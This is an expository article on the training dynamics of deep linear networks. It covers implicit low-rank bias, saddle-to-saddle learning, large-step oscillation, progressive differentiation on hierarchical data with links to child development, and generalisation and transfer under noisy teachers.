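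The backward pass multiplies the output error by the transposes of the same matrices. With Gaussian initial weights, this strongly amplifies a few directions of the error and almost eliminates the rest, so the early layers receive hardly any signal about most of the task. Saxe and colleagues concluded that preserving average length is not enough. As many singular values as possible of the end-to-end Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, should be close to a common value of order 1. They called this condition dynamical isometry.

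Orthogonal weights satisfy the condition exactly in a linear network, but they do not start the network aligned. If the weight matrices are square, we can choose hidden directions on which every layer acts as the identity, and the layers are then balanced. But the directions that come out of the last layer are a randomly rotated copy of V instead of the output directions U, so the one-mode equation does not strictly apply. The evidence that learning time is independent of depth from this start therefore comes from the MNIST simulation.

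Saxe and colleagues also computed the singular values of the Jacobian in nonlinear tanh networks with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons and orthogonal weights multiplied by a gain g. With g below 1, the singular values became extremely small. At g = 1, a substantial fraction stayed of order 1, even for inputs large enough to drive tanh into its nonlinear range. With g slightly above 1, they spread out, though at g = 1.1 the spread was mild compared with that of linear networks with Gaussian weights. These results show that error signals can pass through such a network at the start of training. Saxe and colleagues expected this to speed up learning in very deep nonlinear networks, but these calculations do not measure learning times.

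### Depth and the preference for low rank

When the initial weights are small, deeper networks learn the modes at more distinct times. For example, suppose two modes with s = 2.646 and s = 1 both start at u0 = 0.001. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has reached 1.9% of its final strength in a network with two weight matrices and 0.4% in one with three. On a whitened task with enough hidden units, depth affects only the timing, because the network eventually learns every mode. If the training data leave part of the matrix being learned undetermined, the final solution also depends on depth.

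Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, studied such a case, matrix completion, in which a network sees some entries of a matrix and has to fill in the others. The product of its weight matrices is its estimate of the whole matrix. Many matrices fit the observed entries, so the training method decides which one the network learns. For gradient flow from a balanced start, they proved that each singular value σ of the product changes at a rate of

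L·σ^(2−2/L) · (downward slope of the error along that singular direction).

This holds for any smooth (analytic) error function, even if the singular vectors rotate during training. With squared error, whitened inputs and an aligned start, the slope is s − σ and the formula reduces to the one-mode equation. Arora and colleagues also proved that if the singular vectors stop moving, they match those of the gradient.

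A small example, also based on their work, shows how depth can favour low rank. Suppose the training data consist of one measurement of the matrix, the singular vectors have stopped moving, and the measurement pushes one singular value half as hard as another. Both values start at 0.001, and training stops when the larger reaches 1. The smaller ends at 0.50 with one weight matrix, 0.032 with two, 0.006 with three and 0.004 with four. With three or more, the smaller value would stay below a fixed limit however large the other grew.

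The theorem on the rate is general, but the step from it to a low-rank solution rests only on experiments and on the one-measurement case, which assumes fixed singular vectors. Arora and colleagues trained networks to complete 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. When few entries were known, networks with three or four weight matrices recovered the missing entries much more accurately than those with two. All depths did well when many entries were known. Smaller starting weights strengthened the low-rank tendency of the two-layer networks but made no visible difference to the deeper ones.

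An earlier conjecture held that a two-layer network trained from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Arora and colleagues extended the main theorem behind this conjecture to any depth, which made the effect of depth in their experiments harder to explain. The theorem covers only measurements described by commuting matrices. In the experiments with few known entries, the networks found solutions with a larger nuclear norm but a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of rank, than the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) gives a later example in which gradient descent lowers the rank while every norm of the solution grows towards infinity. These results suggest that the path of training, rather than the minimisation of a norm, explains the tendency towards low rank.

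### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) describes that path for random starting weights that need not be balanced. It compares networks with w units in each hidden layer and starting weights of variance w^−γ. When w is large, networks with γ below 1 start close to a global minimum and train in the lazy regime, while those with γ above 1 start close to a saddle and far from any minimum.

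They then fixed the width and multiplied the starting weights by a factor α that goes to zero. As α shrinks, the network starts closer to the saddle at zero weights, and its escape time grows like −log α with two matrices and like α^−(L−2) with more, which agrees with the balanced calculation above. Jacot and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the network leaves the saddle along a path on which it behaves like a network with one hidden unit per layer, and that this path leads to a critical point where the product of the matrices has rank one. If the layers are wide enough and this point does not minimise the error, it is another saddle. The proof requires the gradient at zero to have a unique largest singular value. The result then holds with probability 1 for up to three matrices and with probability at least one half for more.

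They conjecture that the network then leaves the rank-one saddle as if it had two hidden units per layer, reaches a rank-two saddle, and so on until it fits the data. One obstacle to a proof is that the network might approach the next saddle along an exceptional direction, which random starting weights rule out only at the origin. Networks with more than two matrices are harder still, because the error surface around a rank-one saddle curves upwards in some directions and is almost flat in those that lead away. For an aligned start in which all modes have the same, very small strength, the independent one-mode equations already give the whole sequence.

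Their simulations support the conjecture. A network with four matrices and 100 units per hidden layer, trained to complete a 10 by 10 matrix of rank 3, passed through three plateaus. In another test, networks had to recover a 30 by 30 matrix of rank 1 from a fifth of its entries. Lazy networks ended with almost full rank and predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero. The error of networks with small starting weights approached zero, but they took longer to train because the plateaus lengthen as the starting weights shrink.

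Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, discuss a related result for diagonal linear networks, which multiply several vectors entry by entry. When the weights start small, gradient flow ends close to the solution whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, and this solution usually has few nonzero entries. They describe the extension to realistic nonlinear networks as a conjecture. Experiments have found several plateaus in networks of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. However, according to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), earlier proofs for deep nonlinear networks relied on an equivalence to linear ones.

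### Larger steps

All these results assume gradient flow or very small steps. Near the balanced solution, one step of gradient descent multiplies a small deviation in a mode's strength by 1 − η·L·s^(2−2/L). If η exceeds 2/(L·s^(2−2/L)), the deviation grows and the mode cannot converge. This threshold is lowest for the strongest mode, which the network learns first, so that mode is also the first to become unstable as the learning rate rises. For s above 1, the threshold falls with depth.

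Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, showed that just above the threshold, training oscillates rather than diverging at once. Each mode whose threshold is below η alternates between values below and above s, while the weaker modes converge as usual. At still larger learning rates, the oscillation repeatedly doubles its period and then becomes chaotic. They tested a network with three matrices and target singular values of 10, 9.5 and 9, for which the thresholds are about 0.031, 0.033 and 0.036. As predicted, the number of modes that kept oscillating rose from one to three as the learning rate increased.

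Large steps also break the conservation law that keeps the difference between layers fixed. For one mode in a two-layer network, let r = s − ab be the remaining error. A step changes a to a + ηbr and b to b + ηar, which multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². With small steps, r goes to zero before this factor has much effect. If the mode keeps oscillating, r does not go to zero, and the imbalance decays towards zero. Ghosh and colleagues prove a version of this for deeper networks that start with one layer at zero and the others at a small multiple of the identity, for a range of learning rates above the threshold. They also show that the balanced solution has the lowest maximum curvature of all solutions. Large steps can therefore erase differences in layer size that would otherwise persist in the hidden representation.

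Ghosh and colleagues' analysis assumes that the singular vectors are already fixed and describes the oscillation after the layers have become balanced, so it does not cover all of training at a large learning rate. Nonlinear networks may also behave differently because, as the paper points out, their solutions often have directions of negative curvature, which allow training to escape instead of oscillating indefinitely.

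## Hierarchically structured data and the order in which distinctions are learned

In a real task, the strengths of the modes come from the structure of the data. In their paper on semantic development, Saxe and colleagues calculate these strengths for items that form a hierarchy, such as living things that divide into animals and plants, and animals that divide into birds and fish. Broad distinctions have stronger modes than fine ones, so a two-layer linear network that starts from small weights learns the broad ones first.

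The paper aimed to explain how children acquire this kind of knowledge. Developmental psychologists have found that children generally grasp broad categories before narrow ones, and that their understanding can change abruptly after long periods of little progress. Children also hold some false beliefs that they can't have learned from experience, such as that worms have bones. Nonlinear networks had already reproduced the broad-to-narrow order in simulations, but nobody had derived it mathematically.

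### Four living things

The paper's main example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input unit (a one-hot input), and there are seven output features. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one feature of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The target is 1 if the item has the feature and 0 otherwise.

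With one-hot inputs, Σxx is the identity and the columns of Σyx are the items' feature lists. Each entry of ΣyxᵀΣyx is the number of features that a pair of items shares. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the input directions, and its eigenvalues are the squared strengths. An item shares three features with itself, two with its closest relative and one with each of the others. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) therefore has the eigenvalue 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) has 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The patterns (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) each have 3 − 2 = 1.

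| Distinction | Strength | Input direction (canary, salmon, oak, rose) | Output direction (grow, move, roots, fly, swim, bark, petals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: what all items share | √7 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | (2, 1, 1, ½, ½, ½, ½)/√7 |
| Animal or plant | √3 | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | (0, 1, −1, ½, ½, −½, −½)/√3 |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 |
| Oak or rose | 1 | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 |

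Each mode's strength follows the S-shaped curve derived earlier. Let A1, A2 and A3 be the current strengths of the first three modes (the fourth has the same curve as the third). In the hidden layer, the canary's inner product with itself is A1/4 + A2/4 + A3/2, with the salmon it is A1/4 + A2/4 − A3/2, and with the oak it is A1/4 − A2/4. If every mode starts at 0.001, these formulas give the following cosines between hidden representations. The last column shows the network's output for the feature "fly" when the input is the salmon.

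| Time | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak | "Fly" for the salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5τ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 2τ | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| 2.6τ | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 3τ | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 4τ | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0 |

At 1.5τ the network has learned about half of the first mode and little else, so all four items lie close together. By 2.6τ the animals have moved away from the plants, but the canary and the salmon, which separate last, still nearly coincide. Saxe and colleagues call this sequence progressive differentiation. A single-matrix network that starts from zero weights doesn't show it. All its modes grow in proportion, so the cosines between its outputs for different items stay the same throughout training.

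The stages are more distinct when the items have a larger share of their features in common. If each item had ten features of its own instead of one, the squared strengths would be 16, 12 and 10, and the half-learning times would be 1.04τ, 1.18τ and 1.27τ instead of 1.49τ, 2.15τ and 3.45τ. The network would still learn the three levels in the same order, but at almost the same time.

### Why a tree produces this order

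To show that the example is typical, Saxe and colleagues analyse the kind of branching data they used in their 2013 simulations. Each feature starts at the root of a tree as +1 or −1, with equal probability, and its sign flips with a small probability ε along each branch down to the items at the leaves. Each branch multiplies the expected correlation by 1 − 2ε. If two items sit n branches below their closest common ancestor, the average product of their feature values is therefore (1 − 2ε)^(2n) when there are many features, so their similarity depends only on how far up the tree that ancestor is.

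This structure determines the input directions. Each branching point has patterns over the items that are constant within each branch below the point, sum to zero across those branches and are zero everywhere else. An item outside these branches is equally similar to every item inside them, so when such a pattern is multiplied by the similarity matrix, its positive and negative parts cancel and the result for that item is zero. For an item inside, the multiplication only rescales the pattern's value. The pattern is therefore an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue λ is the inside item's total similarity to its own branch (including itself) minus its total similarity to one other branch below the same point.

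In the preprint's supplement, Saxe and colleagues work this out for a regular tree with P items. Number the levels from 0 at the root, let Mk be the number of nodes at level k, and let qk be the similarity of two items whose closest common ancestor is at level k (with q at level −1 set to 0). A split into branches at level l then has the eigenvalue

λl = P · sum over k ≥ l of (qk − qk−1)/Mk,

and the strength is the square root of λl times the number of features. Level 0 stands for the uniform pattern. Every term in the sum is positive and finer splits have fewer terms, so the strength must fall from one level to the next. For a tree with four leaves and ε = 0.1, the eigenvalues are 2.46, 0.82 and 0.36. One-hot inputs aren't essential to the result. Any orthogonal input patterns of unit length give the same strengths and learning times.

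Saxe and colleagues describe progressive differentiation as inevitable when a deep network learns hierarchical data. Their proof covers a branching process that makes even distantly related items positively similar, but other hierarchies need not have this property. Suppose eight items form two kingdoms, each with two groups of two. Let every item have a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.6 with its partner, −0.2 with each item in the other group in its kingdom and 0 with each item in the other kingdom. The eigenvalue is 1.2 for the split between kingdoms, 2.0 for the split between groups and 0.4 for the split between partners, so the network learns the split between groups first.

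The paper uses this possibility to explain why people name things fastest at an intermediate level, such as "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin", and why they often learn that level first in artificial category-learning experiments. Saxe and colleagues point out that this need not contradict the broad-to-fine order seen in infants, because the naming studies generally involve older people. Because the theory can produce either order, observing one of them in people only weakly tests the theory unless the experimenter also knows how similar the items are.

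### Transient false beliefs

No training example pairs the salmon with flying, yet the network's output for that combination rises to about 0.38 near 2.6τ before returning to 0. Each mode contributes its current strength times the salmon's entry in the input direction times the entry for "fly" in the output direction. The three contributions are

A1/(4√7) + A2/(4√3) − A3/2.

The first two each grow to ¼, and the third eventually cancels them by reaching −½. At 2.6τ they are 0.249, 0.206 and −0.077. The network has learned that the salmon is an animal and that half of the animals fly, but it has barely begun to separate the salmon from the canary. With a starting strength of 10⁻⁶, the stages overlap less and the peak rises to 0.48, close to the limit of ½. Other errors appear and fade earlier. For example, the output for "roots" given the salmon peaks at about 0.31 near 1.8τ, before the network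 has separated animals from plants.

Saxe and colleagues call these errors illusory correlations. They can occur when the modes contribute to the same output with different signs. If two modes have nearly equal strengths s and s − Δ, the error lasts for roughly τ(Δ/s²)·ln(s/ε), where ε here is the small starting strength. Gradient flow never increases the total error, which in the example falls from 6 to about 0.8 by 2.6τ. It can increase the error on one output if the error on the other outputs falls by more.

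In a single-matrix network with zero initial weights, the output for any item and feature is the target multiplied by 1 − exp(−t/τ). The target for the salmon and "fly" is 0, so the output stays at 0. If the initial weights are not zero, the output can be wrong at first, but it always moves towards the target. Saxe's *Précis of Deep linear neural networks* lists illusory correlations among the effects of depth alone.

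These curves are derived for the network, and their link to children is looser. Saxe and colleagues note that children also hold false beliefs that experience can't have taught them, but don't fit the curves to the rise and fall of any particular belief.

### Typical items and coherent categories

People judge some members of a category to be more typical than others. A sparrow, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin, and people confirm that it is a bird more quickly. Saxe and colleagues define the typicality of item i for a distinction as vi, its entry in the mode's input direction, and the prototype as the output direction u. If yim is the value of feature m for item i, the singular value decomposition gives

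vi = (1/s) · sum over features of um·yim

um = (1/s) · sum over items of vi·yim.

(The paper defines Σyx as an average, which multiplies both by 1/P.) An item is typical if it has the features that matter for the distinction, and a feature matters if typical items have it. These definitions depend on each other, and the decomposition satisfies both at once. The network also learns the item and feature vectors together. If a sparrow, a robin and a penguin all have feathers but only the first two fly, the strongest mode has entries of 0.66 for the sparrow and the robin and 0.37 for the penguin.

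A mode's contribution to an output is s·um·vi, so a more typical item provably produces a larger response. Matching people's reaction times also requires assuming that a larger response leads to a faster reaction. Saxe and colleagues restrict the definition of typicality to binary trees, in which each mode corresponds to one distinction. In an ideal tree with unlimited features, all members of a category are equally typical, so differences in typicality must come from irregularities in a finite set of features.

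They treat the coherence of a category in two ways. For hierarchies, it is the strength of the corresponding mode, which makes it a theorem that the network learns coherent categories faster. For a category hidden in noise, they use a separate formula. Suppose a data set has No items and Nf features, and that Ko of the items tend to share Kf of the features. These features occur in these items with probability p, and every other pairing occurs with a lower probability q. The coherence is

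C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · Ko·Kf / √(No·Nf).

For large data sets, the learned modes don't reflect the category at all if C is 1 or less, although the network can still memorise the individual features. As C grows above 1, the modes match the category better.

Saxe and colleagues call the threshold permissive. They write that the network can easily learn a category of 40 items and 40 features in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 features when the signal-to-noise ratio (the factor in square brackets) is 1, which gives a coherence of 1.26. But by their formula, the squared overlap between the learned feature pattern and the true one is only 0.19 in this case, where 1 is a perfect match. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, the overlap is 0.77.

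Coherence also depends on the whole data set. If the canary and the rose in the four-item task both gain the feature "brightly coloured", the animal–plant split keeps its strength of √3, but the third mode now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak, with a strength of 1.36. The salmon is therefore in a new grouping, although its own features have not changed.

### Generalising from a new fact

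Children who learn that one animal has an unfamiliar property tend to extend it to many other things, while older children extend it only to close relatives. To model this, Saxe and colleagues add an output unit for the new property and train only the weights from the hidden layer to that unit. If hi is the hidden representation of the item with the property, gradient descent from zero brings these weights to hi/‖hi‖². The output for another item j is then

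hj·hi / ‖hi‖².

In the four-item example, all hidden representations have the same length at any given time, so this output equals the cosine in the table above. If the network learns at 1.5τ that canaries have a new property, its output for that property is 0.95 for the salmon and 0.77 for the oak. If it learns the property at the end of training, the outputs are 0.37 and 0.14. This narrowing follows from progressive differentiation and agrees qualitatively with studies of children. Training only the new weights is an extra assumption, which keeps the new fact from disturbing what the network has already learned.

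A similar formula applies when the network learns that a new item has a familiar feature. The network trains only the new item's input weights. In each feature's hidden representation, the entry for a mode is u_m times the square root of the mode's current strength. If the fully trained network learns that a new item moves, its outputs for that item are 0.79 for "grow", 0.5 each for "fly" and "swim", and −0.21 for "roots".

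### Similarity across separately trained networks

Two networks that start aligned and balanced can differ in the activity of every hidden unit and still have the same similarity matrix, because rotating the hidden space doesn't change the matrix. Saxe and colleagues checked this on the four-item data with networks of 32 hidden units. Two networks with small random initial weights ended with nearly identical similarity matrices, but two with large initial weights did not, even though all four had learned the same task.

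They connect this to findings that patterns of brain activity have a similar structure across people, and even between humans and monkeys. They suggest that these brains may be approximately optimal learners in a common environment, where "optimal" means using the smallest weights that perform the task. In the preprint they call this speculative, and the network results don't show that brains use such weights.

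### Clusters, rings, grids and orderings

The same method applies to data without a hierarchy. Saxe and colleagues represent each kind of structure as a graph that links related items, and draw features at random so that linked items tend to have similar values. With many features, the strength of a pattern over the items is proportional to 1/√ζ, where ζ is the pattern's eigenvalue in the inverse covariance matrix of the items and is small if the pattern changes little across links. The network therefore learns smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones.

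For items in a ring, such as places around a coast, the patterns are sine waves. In the paper's example of 20 items, a wave that goes once around the ring has 75% of the strength of the uniform pattern, while one that changes sign at every step has 18%. So the network learns the rough location of each item first and adds detail later. Sine waves also approximate the patterns for large grids.

When the data form separate clusters, the strongest patterns mark which cluster an item belongs to. In the paper's example, the pattern for a cluster of four items is about 7.4 times as strong as the patterns that distinguish its members.

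In a strict ordering, such as a dominance hierarchy, each item has all the features of the items that come after it. With three items and the feature lists (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the strongest mode has entries of 0.74, 0.59 and 0.33, which already put the items in order. Saxe and colleagues also combine a tree with features that cut across it, such as male and female. The hidden layer then gains directions that span different branches.

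Some earlier Bayesian models of this kind of learning choose among candidate structures that the modeller has supplied. A linear network learns without such a list, but it also doesn't identify the structure as a tree or a ring. Someone has to recognise the form from the directions the network has learned.

### Tests in people and nonlinear networks

The original evidence that the theory applies to nonlinear networks is a visual comparison. Saxe and colleagues plot the hidden representations from an earlier nonlinear simulation of animals and plants beside the formula's predictions for tree-structured data, and both show the same successive splits. The tanh network in the 2013 paper gives a more quantitative match, though on a task that needs no nonlinearity.

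Rubruck, Saxe and Summerfield (2023) tested the order of learning directly in *Learning Dynamics of Semantic Knowledge in Humans and Neural Networks*. They trained 49 adults to match pictures of planets to properties with the same four-item, seven-feature structure. On each trial, participants chose three properties and then saw the correct answer. Over eight blocks, they learned the top-level property fastest and did better on the middle level than on the lowest.

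This agrees with the predicted order, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The top property is correct for every planet, so participants can learn it without telling the planets apart, and a given middle property is correct for two planets instead of one. Distinct stages should also make the gap between levels change over time, but the interaction between level and block was not significant (p = 0.067, although the printed F value of 0.251 would imply a p value close to 1).

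Rubruck and colleagues also compared participants' choices with the outputs of two-layer linear and ReLU networks, whose initial weight variances were set by a factor ranging from 1 down to 0.00001. The choices were closest to the outputs of networks with small initial weights. This fits the theory, but they did not include a single-matrix network, which would have tested more directly whether depth is necessary.

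*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a stage before the first distinction. It adds bias terms, which are weights from an input that always equals 1, to the linear network and proves that on symmetric hierarchical tasks the network first learns to produce the average target for every item. In the four-item task, a bias in the input layer multiplies the strength of the uniform mode by √5 and leaves the other modes unchanged. The uniform mode's half-learning time falls from 1.49τ to 0.60τ, while the animal–plant mode's stays at 2.15τ. Between these two times, the network's output for "fly" is about ¼ for all four items, including the oak.

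Rubruck and colleagues found the same early phase in nonlinear convolutional networks that learned hierarchical labels for handwritten digits. They replicated it with photographs and with labels that had no hierarchy. They also report signs of it in people who trained on the hierarchical task for three days, based on how often participants correctly rejected properties that an item lacked. Even without bias terms, correlations among the inputs can produce the same phase.

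## Finite and noisy training data

The formulas so far assume that Σyx describes the task exactly. But real training sets are finite and their targets contain errors, so Σyx mixes the structure of the task with noise specific to the sample, and gradient flow learns both. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) calculates how noise changes each mode and uses the result to derive the network's error on new inputs at every moment of training.

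### A noisy teacher

The analysis uses a teacher–student model, in which one process generates the data and a second model has to learn from them (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). Here the teacher is a linear map W̄ with only a few modes, and the student is a deep linear network with small initial weights.

Suppose there are N inputs and αN outputs, with α at most 1. The training set has N orthonormal input vectors. Each target is the teacher's output plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/N in every entry. With sums over the examples, Σxx is the identity and

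Σyx = W̄ + Z,

where Z is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/N. This scaling keeps the singular values of Z of order 1 however large N is, so a teacher mode's strength s is also its signal-to-noise ratio.

In any single example, the noise is much larger than the signal. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and one teacher mode of strength 2, the teacher's output has an average squared length of 0.04 over the examples, compared with 1 for the noise. The mode can be detected only because all 100 examples share the same pattern.

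### How noise changes a mode

Without a teacher, the singular values of Σyx spread between 1 − √α and 1 + √α. Adding a teacher mode produces a separate singular value above this range if s exceeds α^(1/4). Lampinen and Ganguli take its size from random matrix theory, in the limit of large N:

ŝ = √((1 + s²)(α + s²)) / s.

The observed strength ŝ is always larger than s, because the noise adds to it. The noise also rotates the singular vectors. Let c be the combined overlap, meaning the cosine between the true and observed input directions times the cosine between the true and observed output directions. Their formula for it simplifies to

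c = (s⁴ − α) / (s²·√((1 + s²)(α + s²))).

If s is below α^(1/4), c is zero. The largest singular value then stays at the noise edge, 1 + √α, and its singular vectors contain no information about the teacher.

With equal numbers of inputs and outputs, α = 1 and the formulas reduce to

ŝ = s + 1/s and c = 1 − 1/s².

The threshold comes from the singular-vector equations for W̄ + Z, which require 1/s to equal the average of ŝ/(ŝ² − σ²) over the singular values σ of the noise. In the square case this average is (ŝ − √(ŝ² − 4))/2, which gives ŝ = s + 1/s. The average reaches its maximum of 1 when ŝ falls to the noise edge at 2, so the equation has no solution above the edge if s is below 1. The overlap c is the derivative of s + 1/s, because increasing s by a small amount adds that amount of uvᵀ to Σyx, which raises ŝ by c times as much.

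A mode of strength 2 therefore appears in the data with strength 2.5 and a combined overlap of 0.75. Its input and output directions are each 30° from the true ones. A mode of strength 1.2 appears with strength 2.03, barely above the noise edge, and a combined overlap of 0.31. Each of its directions is off by about 56°.

### Why stopping early helps

For new inputs with independent entries of variance 1, the expected squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noise-free output is the sum of the squared entries of W2W1 − W̄. Suppose the student starts aligned with the noisy Σyx. Its singular vectors then stay at the observed directions, and its strength u in each mode follows the usual S-shaped curve towards ŝ. A teacher mode contributes

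u² − 2csu + s²

to the test error. This is smallest at u = cs, where it equals s²(1 − c²). But training continues to ŝ, which is larger than cs for two reasons: noise has inflated the strength, and a network with slightly wrong directions does better if it responds less strongly. In the square case, the minimum is 2 − 1/s² and the value at convergence is 2 + 3/s².

| True strength | Observed strength | Combined overlap | Error before training | Lowest error | Error at convergence |
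|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 1.31 | 4.08 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 4.00 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.94 | 16.00 | 1.94 | 2.19 |

Lampinen and Ganguli divide the error by the sum of the teacher's squared strengths, which makes the values for the mode of strength 2 equal to 1, 0.44 and 0.69. For the mode of strength 1.2, full training gives a larger error than not learning the mode. The two errors are equal at s = √3, or about 1.73, so a detectable mode may not be worth learning completely.

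The pure noise modes add far more test error in total. In a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and at least as many hidden units, fitting all of them adds about 100 to the test error. Early stopping avoids most of this error because the network learns strong modes first. Lampinen and Ganguli describe a "detection wave" that moves down the singular values of Σyx during training. At time t it has reached roughly the strength (τ/2t)·ln(ŝ/u0), where u0 is the starting strength. (They give this threshold as t/τ, but their learning curve implies that it falls with time.) Test error falls as the wave passes the teacher's modes and rises once it reaches the noise modes.

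With u0 = 0.001, the mode of strength 2 reaches its best value, u = 1.5, at 1.65τ, and the noise modes at the edge are half learned at 1.90τ. Because these times are so close, the noise modes already contribute about 1.1 to the error at 1.65τ in a network with 100 inputs and outputs. Starting from u0 = 10⁻⁶ reduces that contribution to about 0.04 when the mode of strength 2 reaches its best value, so smaller initial weights make early stopping more effective. They help much less with the mode of strength 1.2, which from u0 = 0.001 is half learned at 1.87τ, almost at the same time as the strongest noise modes.

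Early stopping also works less well when the teacher has several modes, because no single stopping time suits them all. If the strengths are 4 and 2, the network has overfitted the first mode by the time it fits the second one best. The combined error is then about 3.94, compared with 3.69 if each mode could stop separately. Lampinen and Ganguli therefore propose replacing gradient descent with a method that computes the singular value decomposition of Σyx, discards the singular values inside the noise range, and shrinks each remaining ŝ to the corresponding value of cs. In the square case that value is √(ŝ² − 4), so 2.5 becomes 1.5. The method provably does at least as well as gradient descent with the best stopping time, but only in this model, where the inputs are white and the noise level is known.

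### Width, depth and the number of examples

Lampinen and Ganguli compared the theory with simulated students that had 100 inputs, 50 hidden units and 50 outputs, and teachers with one or three modes. Students initialized in alignment with Σyx matched the predicted training and test errors very closely. Students initialized with random singular vectors lagged behind because these vectors first had to align with Σyx, but their lowest test errors were almost the same. The lag was longer with four weight matrices than with two.

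The number of hidden units also made little difference to the lowest test error, as long as the student had at least as many units as the teacher had modes. Extra units only allow the student to fit more noise later. Lampinen and Ganguli conclude that a useful bound on generalisation error must account for the structure of the task, because a bound based on network size alone would be very loose.

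More data makes weak modes easier to detect. If the number of examples P is larger than the number of inputs N, the effective strength of every teacher mode is s·√(P/N). With four times as many examples as inputs, the mode of strength 1.2 behaves like one of strength 2.4 when P = N, and its lowest error on Lampinen and Ganguli's scale falls from 0.91 to 0.32. Learning is also faster by a factor of P/N.

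When there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the examples don't cover every input direction. Gradient descent never changes the student's response to the uncovered directions, so whatever the initial weights produce there remains as test error. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), an earlier analysis of networks with one output, also found that large initial weights harm generalisation when data are limited.

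The lowest error reached during training always falls with more examples, but the error at convergence can rise. In the square case with N = 100, the fitted noise contributes about 50 to the final error with 50 examples, 100 with 100 examples and 50 with 200. Until the number of examples P reaches N, each new example adds a noisy direction for the student to fit. Further examples average the noise out.

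These calculations use orthonormal or otherwise whitened inputs. When Lampinen and Ganguli used random Gaussian inputs instead, the lowest errors were slightly higher than those for orthogonal inputs but strongly correlated with them.

### Randomised labels

Earlier experiments showed that nonlinear networks can memorise data with shuffled labels, though often more slowly than they learn the original data. Lampinen and Ganguli reproduce this effect in the linear model by replacing the targets with random numbers of the same overall variance. This spreads the variance, which was concentrated in a few teacher modes, over all the modes of Σyx, none of which is very strong.

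For example, suppose a teacher has 100 inputs and outputs and a single mode of strength 6. In the structured data, the mode appears with strength 6.17, and a student starting from u0 = 0.001 half-learns it at 0.71τ. After randomisation, the strongest mode has strength 2.33 and is half learned at 1.66τ. A student with enough hidden units eventually fits both data sets perfectly, but its training error starts to fall later on the randomised data.

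### Joint training with a related task

A second task can help the student detect a mode that is too weak to detect from the target task alone. Lampinen and Ganguli train one network to produce the outputs of both tasks, with shared inputs and hidden units. They define the transfer benefit as the network's lowest test error on the target task when trained on that task alone, minus its lowest test error on the target task when trained on both. A negative benefit means the second task interferes with the target task.

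The benefit of learning two tasks together provably depends only on the noise level, the strengths of the two teachers' modes and the overlaps between their input directions. Because the output directions don't matter, two tasks can help each other if they rely on the same input features, even if they require unrelated responses.

If each task has one mode of strength s and their input directions have a positive overlap q, the combined task has modes of strength s√(1 + q) and s√(1 − q). The first represents what the tasks share, and the second represents how they differ. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs per task, the detection threshold is 0.84 for one task and 1 for the combined task. Two tasks of strength 0.8 are undetectable separately, but their shared mode is detectable in the combined task if q is above 0.56. But two tasks of strength 2 with q = 0.8 produce a shared mode of strength 2.68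 and a difference mode of strength 0.89, which is too weak to detect.

A strong auxiliary task helps more than a weak one. For a target task of strength 0.84, the theory gives a lowest normalised error of 1 without an auxiliary task, and about 0.50 with an auxiliary task of strength 3 and identical input directions. Even unrelated tasks can interfere with each other. For a target task of strength 3, adding an auxiliary task of strength 6 with a perpendicular input direction raises the target error from about 0.16 to 0.22, because noise from the auxiliary task's strong mode enters the target outputs. These figures leave out the pure noise modes. For a target task of strength 100, any benefit or harm is tiny, and the effect is harmful unless the tasks are very well aligned.

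*Features are fate* (2024) objects that this work considers only generalisation error and does not compare transfer with a network trained from scratch. The second objection doesn't fit the definition of transfer benefit, which is the error of separately trained networks minus that of jointly trained ones. But this comparison covers only simultaneous training, not the reuse of features from a task the network learned earlier.

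### The 2018 tests in nonlinear networks

Lampinen and Ganguli repeated the single-task simulations with leaky ReLU hidden units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and scale down negative ones. They used networks with one or three hidden layers and kept the same layer sizes and linear teachers, which had one or three modes. Test error again fell in stages, levelled off and then rose, but the nonlinear networks, especially the deeper ones, started to overfit earlier than the linear networks. They suggest that a nonlinear network can learn noise along with a strong signal mode, whereas perpendicular modes in a linear network stay separate.

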